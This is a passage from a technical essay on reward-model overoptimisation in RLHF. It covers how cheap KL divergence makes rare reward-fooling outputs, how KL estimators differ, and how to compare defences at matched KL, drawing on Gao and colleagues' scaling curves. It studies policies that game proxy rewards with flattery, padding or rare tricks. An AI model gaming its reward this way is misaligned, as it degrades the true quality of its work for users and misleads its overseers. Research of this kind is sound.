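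The construction is simple. Pick a threshold $t$, and raise the total probability of all responses that score above it to $10/t$. Each of them adds at least $t$ to the sum, so the average rises by roughly 10 or more. The cost in KL is about

$$\frac{10}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{\Pr(\text{reward} > t)}.$$

Suppose the chance that the reward exceeds $t$ is $t^{-3}$, a power law. With $t$ at 1,000, raising the frequency of responses above the threshold from one in a billion to 1% increases the average reward by about 15 and requires a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. With $t$ at a million, the same increase in average reward requires 0.0003 nats. Under an exponential tail, where the chance of exceeding $t$ is $\exp(-t)$, an increase of 10 requires about 10 nats at either threshold.

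The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find one. *Catastrophic Goodhart* considers it more likely that reward and KL both grow under an ordinary penalty. It is more pessimistic about runs that hold KL at a target. In these runs, a policy can raise its proxy reward by making its hacks more extreme, and stay at the KL target by hacking less often or giving up quality elsewhere. Giving up quality is much less of a disadvantage once the proxy reward is large. This argument is informal, but it applies to exactly the kind of run that an evaluator might use to match KL.

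*Catastrophic Goodhart* tested two real reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model and Starling 7B-alpha. The OpenAssistant model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. Starling's scores for random sequences were ambiguous.

Sampling reveals little about the far tail, so a second test searched for token sequences that Starling scored as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, while the chat model averaged 0.33. Its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model but would gain only about 0.02 in reward.

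So the two models appear to be light-tailed. This suggests that their errors are too, but doesn't prove it, and no search covers more than a tiny part of the possible sequences. A model with a limited context has finitely many inputs, so its rewards can't strictly be heavy-tailed, but they could behave as if they were over the range a policy can reach. Putting a ceiling on the reward removes this danger, which is a reason to use one regardless of its effect on speed. A ceiling can cause trouble where the true reward is itself heavy-tailed, as with financial returns, because a trading agent gets no extra reward for gains above it.

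### Rare outputs are cheap

A less exotic problem arises even with bounded rewards. To raise the probability of some kind of output from $p$ to $q$, leaving everything else in proportion, a policy pays

$$\mathrm{KL} = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

Suppose 1% of the initial policy's answers contain a trick that fools the reward model. Raising that share to 100% requires a KL divergence of $\ln 100 = 4.6$ nats. Raising a one-in-a-million trick to 50% requires 6.2 nats. Each is less than the 8 nats that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for in some of their runs.

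The KL needed to make a policy use a trick depends on the combined probability, under the initial policy, of all responses that share it. A flattering opening sentence may appear in many thousands of different answers, each extremely unlikely on its own, but only the total frequency of such openings matters. A KL budget therefore protects well against gibberish like the sequence that fooled Starling, which would take about 1,340 nats to produce every time, but gives little protection against a plausible response that the initial policy occasionally produces.

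The square-root bound still holds in such cases, but it is easy to misapply. Suppose the error is 1 for the one-in-a-million output and 0 for everything else. The error's standard deviation under the initial policy is 0.001. Using that figure for $s$ would imply that 6.2 nats can add at most 0.0035 to the average error, but the policy has added 0.5. The smallest valid $s$ is about 0.19, because the sub-Gaussian condition accounts for rare large errors. An evaluator who samples 10,000 responses from the initial policy will almost certainly not see the output, and so will estimate $s$ as zero.

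### KL that buys nothing

A policy can also increase its KL through changes that affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward. If we group responses that have the same proxy reward and the same gold reward, the total KL is the KL between the policy's and the reference model's group probabilities, plus the average KL within groups. Only changes to the group probabilities can affect either reward. The tilted policy has zero KL within groups because it multiplies the probability of every response in a group by the same factor.

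A trained policy may accumulate a good deal of KL divergence from changes that don't affect reward. If the initial policy opens half its answers with "Sure" and training incidentally makes all of them open that way, the change adds 0.69 nats. Ten independent habits like this add 6.9 nats and shift the run's gold reward to the right on a plot against KL, as though the reward were easier to exploit. A defence that only reduced such drift would look better at equal KL without making the proxy more reliable.

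Monteiro Paes and colleagues offer evidence that real runs fall well short of the frontier. They used their formulas to estimate the frontier from samples of the initial policy alone, and about 1,000 responses per prompt were enough. They compared this estimate with PPO, GRPO and best-of-$N$, which draws $N$ responses from the initial policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. On a safety task with a 7-billion-parameter model, the largest possible gain within 9.14 nats was 2.76. Best-of-$N$ reached 2.72, the best of thirteen GRPO settings 2.12, and the best of thirteen PPO settings 2.08.

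These are gains in the reward that the runs were trained on, so errors in that reward can't explain the shortfall. The worst PPO setting gained only 0.92 within the same range of KL, though some runs may not have used the whole range. A defence tested with a well-tuned optimiser could therefore beat a badly tuned baseline at equal KL for reasons unrelated to hacking. The problem is greater when the algorithms differ, and Gao and colleagues warn against using KL as a common measure in that case.

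### The argument for chi-squared

If KL charges too little for rare outputs, another divergence might charge more. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for chi-squared, which for a single prompt is

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} - 1\right].$$

KL averages the logarithm of how many times more likely each response has become, and chi-squared averages that ratio minus 1. A response that has become 1,000 times more likely counts for 6.9 in KL and 999 in chi-squared.

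| Change in an output's probability | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 100% | 0.69 | 1 |
| 20% to 50% | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| 1% to 100% | 4.6 | 99 |
| One in a million to 50% | 6.2 | 250,000 |

Laidlaw and colleagues define a reasonable proxy as one whose rewards correlate with the true reward on the initial policy's behaviour. Call the correlation $\rho$, and measure each gain in standard deviations of that reward under the initial policy. Then for any policy that does nothing the initial policy never does,

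$$\text{gold gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

Suppose $\rho$ is 0.8 and chi-squared is 4. The square root is then 1.2, so a proxy gain above 1.2 standard deviations guarantees some gold gain. The largest possible proxy gain at that chi-squared is 2, which guarantees a gold gain of at least 1.

The proof uses only variances and the correlation, and makes no assumption about tails. In the one-in-a-million example, the same reasoning limits the rise in error to the standard deviation times the square root of chi-squared, or $0.001 \times 500 = 0.5$, which matches the actual rise. The naive use of the KL bound gave a limit more than 100 times too small.

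For some kinds of error, though, KL gives a tighter bound than chi-squared. When a policy shifts a normally distributed error upwards without changing its shape, a KL of 8 nats limits the shift to 4 standard deviations. The corresponding chi-squared is about 8.9 million, which limits the shift only to nearly 3,000 standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that in some settings their formula gives no policy a positive guarantee, even though a policy could improve both rewards. Chi-squared mostly outperformed KL in their experiments, but they used it as a penalty, not to measure distance on a plot.

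They also argue for comparing policies by their *occupancy measures*, the distributions of situations and actions that a policy encounters over time. In a task with many steps, two policies can choose similar actions and still end up in very different situations. In their simulated insulin pump example, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each moment stays close to the initial policy's action distribution, while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. They prove that a penalty on differences between action distributions can't guarantee improvement in general, whether it uses KL, chi-squared or another divergence of the same family.

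This distinction disappears for a language model that answers a prompt once. The whole response is then a single action, and Laidlaw and colleagues show that the two approaches give the same number. For KL, the numbers are equal even if each token counts as an action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the numbers to differ when models train on conversations with several turns or use tools.

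Neither divergence helps if the proxy is badly wrong about responses that the initial policy already gives often. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, study methods that train directly on a fixed set of preferences. They construct a case with three possible answers, one of which is bad and appears in very few comparisons. A labeller may prefer the bad answer by chance, and several standard methods, including one with a chi-squared penalty, then favour it. With a probability of at least about 10%, the resulting policy scores more than 0.15 below the best available policy, on a scale from 0 to 1. In their illustration, the initial policy gives all three answers equally often, so it doesn't have to change much to give the bad answer often.

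Chi-squared would also be hard to use as the horizontal axis of a plot. For whole responses, the ratio between the new and old probabilities can vary by many orders of magnitude, and a few responses with huge ratios may account for nearly all of the average. An estimate from a few thousand samples will usually miss those responses and be far too low. The logarithm in KL shrinks large ratios, so KL is much easier to estimate from the responses that a run already produces. It is also the reason a rare hack adds so little to KL.

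## Measuring KL and matching runs on it

Two papers can plot the same policy at KL values that differ by a factor of ten, because they estimate KL differently. All the usual methods start by drawing responses from the trained policy and computing a *log ratio* for each one:

$$\ell = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

It is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if training has made it less likely.

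### Three estimators

KL is the mean of $\ell$ over the trained policy's responses, so the obvious estimate is the average over a sample. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares this with two alternatives:

$$k_1 = \ell, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\ell^2, \qquad k_3 = e^{-\ell} - 1 + \ell.$$

$k_1$ is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true KL on average, but its values vary widely and can be negative, which KL never is. $k_2$ is never negative but is biased. $k_3$ adds to $k_1$ a term that averages zero and tends to be high when $\ell$ is low. The sum is never negative, and it is unbiased as long as the trained policy can still produce every response the initial policy could.

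The choice of estimator matters a great deal at high KL. If every sampled response has a log ratio of 20, $k_1$ gives 20, $k_2$ gives 200 and $k_3$ gives just over 19.

Schulman tested the three estimators on pairs of normal distributions and concluded that $k_3$ appeared to be strictly better than $k_2$. The first two rows below restate his results, and the third extends his example to a KL of 8 nats. Each cell gives the mean and standard deviation of the estimate from one sample.

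| True KL | $k_1$ | $k_2$ | $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.005 ± 0.10 | 0.005 ± 0.007 | 0.005 ± 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 ± 1.0 | 0.63 ± 0.87 | 0.5 ± 0.85 |
| 8 | 8 ± 4 | 40 ± 34 | 8 ± 2,981 |

At 8 nats, $k_3$ is still unbiased, but it is useless because its mean depends on very rare samples for which $e^{-\ell}$ is enormous. A sample of ordinary size misses them, so the estimate comes out about 1 nat too low. In this example, $k_3$ is more precise than $k_1$ only when the KL is below about 0.63 nats. The KL of a typical token is well below that, but the KL of most whole responses is far above it.

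If the trained policy can no longer produce some responses, $k_3$ is also biased. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, give an example where the initial distribution is uniform between 0 and 2 and the trained one is uniform between 0 and 1. The true KL is 0.69, but $k_3$ averages 0.19 however many samples one draws. The shortfall equals the total probability that the initial policy gave to responses the trained policy can no longer produce, so it is never more than 1 nat.

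In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) compared the estimators by measuring the KL divergence between GPT-2 trained to write positive film reviews and the original GPT-2. They sampled 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts. With one response per prompt, $k_1$ gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while $k_3$ gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. $k_3$ varied so much because of negative reviews, which the original model often wrote and the trained model rarely did. They attribute $k_3$'s lower average to numerical instability, though failing to sample the rarest responses would also lower it.

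They also propose a better estimator. At each position in a sampled response, it computes the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions, then adds these up:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_t \sum_v \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log\frac{\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_0(v \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary and $y_{<t}$ is the response so far. This is a *Rao–Blackwellised* estimator: it replaces a random quantity with its exact average wherever that average is computable. It is unbiased, never negative and never more variable than $k_1$. In the film-review test it gave 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.11. The models already compute the next-token distributions when they score a response, so the extra work is small.

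### Reading the KL axis of a published plot

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* uses $k_2$ for its PPO runs because $k_1$ is noisy and can be negative. Neither the paper's formula nor *llm optimization*, the guide to its code, specifies whether $\ell$ is the log ratio for a token or for a whole response. Most of the runs stay below 150 on the paper's axis. If $\ell$ covers whole responses and varies little between them, 150 corresponds to a KL of about $\sqrt{300} \approx 17$ nats. If the code adds $k_2$ over tokens whose log ratios are mostly small, the true KL could be close to 150 nats.

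Comparisons within one paper are safer, but $k_2$ can distort them too. A run whose responses all have a log ratio of 20 has a KL of 20 and a $k_2$ of 200. Another run, with half its responses at 0 and half at 40, has the same KL but a $k_2$ of 400. Comparing the two runs at equal $k_2$ would therefore put the second at a lower KL than the first.

For best-of-$n$, the same paper calculates KL with the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$ instead of estimating it from samples. This gives 8.4 nats at the paper's maximum of 12,500 responses. According to the paper, this scale differs from its PPO scale, partly because of how KL is calculated, so points at the same plotted KL on its best-of-$n$ and PPO curves can't be treated as matched.

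### The same formulas as a training penalty

Training code also uses $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ as KL penalties. The optimiser follows the penalty's gradient, which can be useless even when the KL estimate is accurate. The code can subtract the estimator from the reward, as PPO implementations usually do with $k_1$, or add it to the loss and differentiate it directly, as GRPO does with $k_3$.

The table shows how much this matters in the two-answer example. It gives the average gradient of each penalty with respect to $\theta$, the log-odds of the long answer, for a policy that initially gave long answers 20% of the time. A positive gradient means the penalty pulls the policy back towards short answers.

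| Penalty | At 50% long answers | At 99% long answers |
|---|---|---|
| True KL | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| $k_1$ in the reward | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| $k_2$ as a loss | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| $k_3$ as a loss | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| $k_1$ as a loss | 0 | 0 |
| $k_3$ in the reward | 0.05 | −0.73 |

Liu and colleagues prove that $k_1$ in the reward and $k_2$ as a loss give the correct gradient on average when the samples come from the current policy. With $k_1$ as a loss, the initial policy drops out of the gradient, leaving only noise. With $k_3$ in the reward, the penalty at 99% pushes the policy further from the initial policy, because the penalty is very large for the short answers that the trained policy rarely gives.

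Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested four of these penalties on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models trained on mathematics. Training with $k_3$ in the reward partly or completely collapsed at every coefficient they tried, and $k_1$ as a loss was often unstable. Training was stable with $k_1$ in the reward and with $k_3$ as a loss, and $k_1$ in the reward scored higher on every evaluation task. For Qwen2.5-7B at a coefficient of 0.05, its average relative gain over $k_3$ as a loss was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. The models were trained for 250 steps with the same coefficient, but the two penalties differ in strength, so some of the gain could come from a difference in KL.

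A matched-KL comparison should measure KL the same way for every run, regardless of the penalty used in training. Amini and colleagues trained some models with the $k_1$ gradient and others with their own gradient, then measured the KL of both groups with their own estimator. They saw the same overall trend when they measured with $k_1$. A "KL" curve from training logs may show whatever quantity that run's penalty used.

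Another weakness of training logs is that their responses may come from a slightly older version of the policy. Amini and colleagues correct for this by weighting each response by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older one. Drawing new responses from the saved checkpoint is simpler and usually more precise, because these weights can vary enormously for long responses.

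### Whole responses and single tokens

The log ratio of a response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens, including the token that ends it. Some logs record this sum divided by the number of tokens, which can change the order of policies as well as the scale. Suppose a policy's answers have 100 tokens and a KL of 10 nats, or 0.1 nats per token. The policy then learns to add 100 tokens of predictable padding, which adds 1 nat. Its whole-response KL rises to 11 nats, but its per-token KL falls to 0.055. Measured per token, the policy appears to have moved back towards the initial policy just as it began to hack the reward by writing longer answers. A defence that keeps answers short would look worse than it is, because its KL is spread over fewer tokens.

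Per-token averages are also ambiguous. For a 100-token response with a log ratio of 10 and a 400-token response with a log ratio of 4, pooling all the tokens gives 0.028 nats per token, while averaging within each response first gives 0.055. The whole-response average is 7 nats.

Whole-response KL is the better quantity to match because the bounds on reward error in the previous section apply to it. However, its values are hard to compare between tasks. A KL of 10 nats is a drastic change to a 50-token summary but could be a slight one to a 2,000-token solution. Both runs also need the same length limit, since cutting off a response removes the missing tokens' log ratios from the total.

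### Sampling temperature

Sampling settings are part of the policy. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely, and *top-p* sampling discards the least likely tokens. Suppose the policy in the two-answer example gives the long answer 65% of the time, which puts it 0.48 nats from the initial policy. Sampling both policies at a temperature of 0.5 raises that share to 78%, lowers the initial policy's share from 20% to 6%, and increases the KL to 1.68 nats.

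Mixing temperatures is worse. If the evaluator samples at 0.5 but computes the log ratios at 1, the average is 0.73, which isn't the KL of either pair of policies. Top-p sampling can make the KL infinite, when the trained policy produces a token that the same rule removes from the initial policy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* lists a top-p of 0.9 for generating answers but 1.0, which discards nothing, for PPO training. The safest choice is a temperature of 1 with no truncation, for both policies and for the responses that receive gold scores. If users will see a different temperature, gold reward at that temperature is worth measuring separately.

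### Which policy counts as the start

Some training methods, such as ProRL, which Liu and colleagues mention, periodically replace the reference policy in the KL penalty with the current policy. After each reset, the logged KL drops to zero, although the policy is still as far from the original as it was before. Adding up the KL from each stage doesn't give the KL from the original policy. In the two-answer example, the KL is 0.22 nats for going from 20% to 50% long answers and 0.69 for going from 50% to 100%. These add up to 0.91, but the KL for going from 20% to 100% is 1.61. The evaluator therefore has to keep the original policy and compute log ratios against it.

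A defence may also change the starting model, for example through extra supervised fine-tuning. Suppose the defended run starts at 10% long answers instead of 20%. When it reaches 50%, its KL is 0.51 nats from its own start and 0.22 nats from the undefended run's start. Measuring both runs from one common policy puts them on the same axis, but the defended run then begins above zero KL and possibly with a different gold reward. Plotting both starting points lets readers separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of reinforcement learning.

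### Averages over prompts

The KL of a policy is an average over prompts, so it can hide where the policy changed. A policy that has moved 50 nats on a tenth of the prompts and not at all on the rest has the same average KL, 5 nats, as one that has moved 5 nats on every prompt.

The square-root bound from the previous section permits an average error of $3.2s$ for the evenly changed policy and only $1.0s$ for the concentrated one. But the concentrated policy's error on the affected prompts could be as large as $10s$. If those prompts all ask for medical advice, for example, matching the average KL could hide large errors in that advice. Reporting KL and gold reward by type of prompt, or at least the 90th percentile of per-prompt KL, would reveal the difference. Every checkpoint should also be measured on the same prompts, because responses can change much more on some prompts than on others.

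### Matching runs step by step

1. Before training, choose the reference policy, the held-out prompts, the sampling settings, the KL estimator and the KL levels at which to compare the runs.
2. Save checkpoints throughout each run. For every checkpoint, draw new responses to the held-out prompts and record the average KL, the average gold reward and the training step. Gold scoring can wait until training has finished, as it does in *llm optimization*, so that the large gold model doesn't take up memory during the run.
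3. For each seed, find the checkpoints just below and just above each KL level, and interpolate gold reward between them. The initial policy serves as a checkpoint at 0 nats.
4. At each level, average the results across seeds, subtract the undefended average from the defended one, and calculate a confidence interval for the difference.
5. List the levels that each run failed to reach.

Interpolation has to come before averaging because KL can grow faster in some seeds than in others. Suppose two seeds of the undefended run both follow the invented curve from earlier, and after 500 steps one is at 10 nats and the other is at 40. Averaging them at that step gives a KL of 25 nats and a gold reward of 1.68, which is below the curve's value of 1.78 at 25 nats.

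Confidence intervals across seeds are often wide. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* uses three PPO seeds for its main PPO plot and one for the others, citing low variance. Suppose three pairs of runs differ by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 at some KL level. The average difference is 0.2, but the usual 95% interval is about −0.05 to 0.45. Sampling more responses per checkpoint would reduce the measurement noise in each run, but not the variation between runs.

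### A small invented example

Here are two runs with one seed each, both starting at a gold reward of 0:

| Step | Undefended: KL | Undefended: gold reward | Defended: KL | Defended: gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 0.80 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 16 | 1.40 | 8 | 1.20 |
| 600 | 36 | 1.00 | 20 | 1.60 |

The evaluator chose 5, 10, 20 and 30 nats in advance. At 10 nats, the undefended run is halfway between its first two checkpoints, so its interpolated gold reward is 1.10. The defended run is a sixth of the way from 8 nats to 20, which gives $1.20 + 0.40/6 = 1.27$. The other levels work the same way:

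| KL level | Undefended | Defended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 1.27 | +0.17 |
| 20 | 1.32 | 1.60 | +0.28 |
| 30 | 1.12 | not reached | – |

At equal steps, the defence is 0.20 behind after 400 steps and 0.60 ahead after 600. At equal KL, it makes no difference at 5 nats and is 0.28 ahead at 20. An evaluator who chose the KL level after seeing these results could report anything from no effect to a gain of 0.28.

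With so few checkpoints, the interpolation method also matters. Interpolating against the square root of KL, which many published plots use as their scale, reduces the difference at 10 nats from 0.17 to 0.13. More checkpoints near the chosen levels would make the two methods agree.

### When the KL ranges don't overlap

The defended run in the example never reaches 30 nats, so the runs can't be compared there. Counting the missing value as a win for the defence would repeat the equal-step error, because the run may just have been slow. Extrapolating from its last two checkpoints would be no better, since gold reward can start falling at any point. The evaluator can train the defended run for longer or lower its KL penalty, though changing the penalty makes it a new run that needs its own label. If the run's KL still levels off below 30 nats, the result shows how far the defence lets the policy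 move, but not what happens to gold reward beyond that point.

When only some defended seeds reach a given KL, say two of five at 30 nats, they may be the ones in which the defence restrained the policy least, which would make them unrepresentative of the rest. Every average should appear with the number of seeds it includes, and a comparison that uses all five seeds can go no higher than the KL that the slowest one reached.

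A run can also cross the same KL level more than once. KL may rise to 12 nats, fall to 9 as a controller raises the penalty, then rise again, with a different gold reward each time it crosses 10. The evaluator needs to choose which crossing to use, such as the first, before training starts, and should still plot the others.

When a published plot cuts off the KL axis, readers may not see that the runs cover different KL ranges. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* cuts its PPO curves at a KL of 150, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues end each plot at the largest KL on their estimated frontier, which varies by task. A table of the highest KL each run reached would show whether a curve stops because the run ended or because the plot was cut off.

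## Gold-reward curves in a controlled experiment

Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human labellers, and many later experiments on defences copy this design. Their test of the KL penalty is still the clearest case of a defence whose benefit disappears when runs are compared at equal KL.

### A reward model in place of labellers

The setting was that of InstructGPT, and the gold reward was the score from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. The experiment had four stages:

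1. The initial policy, a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters after supervised fine-tuning, wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts.
2. The gold model scored both responses, and the one with the higher score always counted as preferred. This gave 100,000 comparisons, of which 10% went into a validation set.
3. Proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters trained on the other 90,000.
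4. Gao and colleagues optimised the policy against each proxy, with PPO or with best-of-$n$, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

The PPO runs had no KL penalty, except in one test. The labels had no noise, which is unrealistic. However, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* later repeated the design using open models, with a quarter of the comparisons mislabelled, and gold reward still fell.

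Reward models have arbitrary zero points and scales, so Gao and colleagues shifted every score to make the initial policy's average 0. They also rescaled each proxy so that its score differences predicted the gold model's preferences as well as possible. Proxy and gold reward can then share a vertical axis, so the distance between the two curves measures how much the rewards differ.

The gold model also makes mistakes. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the response with the highest proxy score out of ten was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100 responses, it was a muddled description of a tornado, with a much higher proxy score and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Curves for single prompts are similarly erratic, and only the average over many prompts is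 smooth. Gao and colleagues also warn that the results may not transfer to human judgement, because reward models' scores are substantially correlated with one another. An error that the proxy and the gold model share would never show up as hacking.

### The two fitted formulas

With $d$ again the square root of KL, Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to best-of-$n$ and another, the one behind the invented example, to reinforcement learning:

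$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d).$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. (The original names are $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but $\beta$ is already the KL coefficient here.)

To find the peak of the RL curve, set its slope to zero:

$$a - b - b\ln d = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*) = b\,d^*.$$

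With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, this gives the invented undefended run's peak of 1.79 at 20 nats. Gold reward returns to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$, which is always $e$ times $d^*$, so a policy has lost everything it gained by the time its KL is about 7.4 times the KL at the peak. For best-of-$n$, gold reward peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and returns to zero at four times the KL at that peak.

The position of the peak is very sensitive to $b$. Lowering $b$ from 0.40 to 0.35 raises the peak by a quarter, from 1.79 to 2.24, but roughly doubles the KL at which it occurs, from 20 nats to 41. Two runs that peak at quite different KLs may therefore have proxies of fairly similar quality.

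The evidence is stronger for the best-of-$n$ formula than for the RL formula. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$ (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$ (about 10 nats). They fitted the RL formula to the low-KL part of each run and checked it against the rest, but they had already seen the rest when they chose the formula. The RL formula also can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. A version with $\ln(1+d)$ fixes the slope but extrapolated substantially worse.

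In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) fitted the RL formula to methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4's judgements of summaries as the gold measure. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well, and Gao and colleagues had found essentially that shape for best-of-$n$. The rise and fall in gold reward and the use of the square root of KL are therefore well supported, but the logarithm is a convenience. For a matched-KL comparison, interpolating between measured checkpoints is safer than reading values off a fitted formula.

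### Reading a curve

The next table follows the invented undefended run and adds a proxy reward that rises linearly, by 1.2 per unit of $d$, roughly as proxy reward did in the real runs at high KL.

| KL (nats) | $d$ | Gold reward | Slope of gold reward | Proxy reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | +0.60 | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.45 | +0.32 | 2.40 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 4.48 | 1.79 | 0 | 5.38 | 3.59 |
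| 64 | 8 | 1.35 | −0.23 | 9.60 | 8.25 |

The early slope shows how much gold reward the policy gains from a small move away from its starting point. Since $\ln 1 = 0$, the coefficient $a$ is the gold reward at 1 nat. The peak is the gold reward a team would get by stopping the run at exactly the right moment. The decline after the peak is the gold reward lost by stopping too late, and it can be gradual enough to go unnoticed over a short stretch of training.

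The gap between the proxy and gold reward curves is the false part of the proxy's gain. At a KL divergence of 4 nats, gold reward is still rising, but 40% of the proxy's gain is already false. Someone who looks only for a fall in gold reward will miss this.

Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between the proxy's slope and $a$ to ordinary noise in the proxy, which makes gold reward rise more slowly than proxy reward. They think the $b$ term comes mostly from the proxy failing on responses unlike its training data. In the table, noise would then account for $0.2d$, or 1.6 of the 8.25 gap at 64 nats. This split depends on the formula, because a quadratic that fitted the same points equally well would divide the gap differently.

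The horizontal axis usually has a square-root scale, so the stretch from 0 to 25 nats is as wide as the stretch from 25 to 100. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains this scale by showing that, for small changes, KL grows with the square of the change. In the two-answer example, raising the share of long answers from 20% to 21% gives a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats, and raising it twice as far, to 22%, gives four times as much, 0.0012 nats.

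Without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The square root of KL is therefore nearly proportional to the step count, so checkpoints saved at regular step intervals appear almost evenly spaced on a square-root KL axis. With a penalty, KL levels off, and later checkpoints cluster together on the plot.

KL can also fall during training. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) plots reward against KL for an ordinary RLHF run, and the curve ends in a hook because KL overshot and then fell as training converged. Stopping at a preset KL could have ended that run too early.

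### Proxies, data and policy size

The curves improved steadily with proxy size. For PPO, Gao and colleagues could fit the curves for every proxy size with the same $a$, while $b$ fell smoothly as the number of parameters grew. The curves therefore start together and separate later, as in the invented example.

More data helped too, but less tidily. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* takes up this question with a simple model, in which gold rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$. In the most favourable case, the gain from $M$ comparisons is at most

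$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{\mathrm{KL},\ \ln(1+2M)\}}.$$

The KL limit is the same square-root bound as before. The data limit holds because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $2M$ normal draws is, on average, at most $\sqrt{2\ln(2M)}$ standard deviations above the mean. The two limits are equal when KL is about $\ln(2M)$, so ten times as much data supports only 2.3 more nats of KL.

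The paper tests this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, with noiseless labels and best-of-$n$, peak gold reward followed $\sqrt{\ln M}$ with an $R^2$ of 0.992. The fit to $\ln M$ was almost as good, at 0.990, but the fit to $\sqrt{M}$ was much worse, at 0.803. The study selected or reweighted samples instead of training a policy, so its KL budgets in nats don't carry over to PPO.

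Comparing policies of different sizes shows why KL is a useful axis. Gao and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter policy as well as their usual smaller one. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. The larger policy had a lower KL after the same number of steps, so a comparison at equal steps could have made it look more resistant to hacking when it had only moved less. Two policy sizes are thin evidence for a general rule, and Rafailov and colleagues found a different pattern with DPO and similar methods. Their 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KLs and began to overoptimise almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimisation. In those methods the policy also serves as the reward model, so a smaller policy means a smaller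 reward model too.

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to predict the effect of a real defence, which is to collect fresh labels and train a new reward model during training. Suppose a run covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, each with a new proxy. If the coefficients stay the same and distances add up, the total gain is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(a - b\ln\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(a - b\ln d + b\ln k).$$

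In the invented example, four stages would raise gold reward at $d = 12$ from 0.07 to 6.73, which seems implausibly large. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. In their most reliable version, each round kept all the earlier labels and restarted from the initial policy. Gold reward at a given KL improved every round, by less each time. Beyond about 200 nats, gold scores turned negative in the first round but not in later ones. However, the formula assumes that each stage continues from the last, and when Wolf and colleagues trained that way, the policy never recovered from overoptimisation in the early rounds. Their rounds were long enough to pass the peak in gold reward, whereas the formula's gain depends on short stages.

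### The KL-penalty test

In this test, Gao and colleagues used a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each and varied only the KL penalty coefficient. The penalised runs reached a higher proxy reward at any given KL, but gold reward depended only on KL, so the penalty affected gold reward in the same way as early stopping.

Here is what other ways of matching the runs would have shown. Let both runs share the invented gold curve, and let proxy reward rise by 1.2 per unit of $d$ without the penalty and by 1.5 with it:

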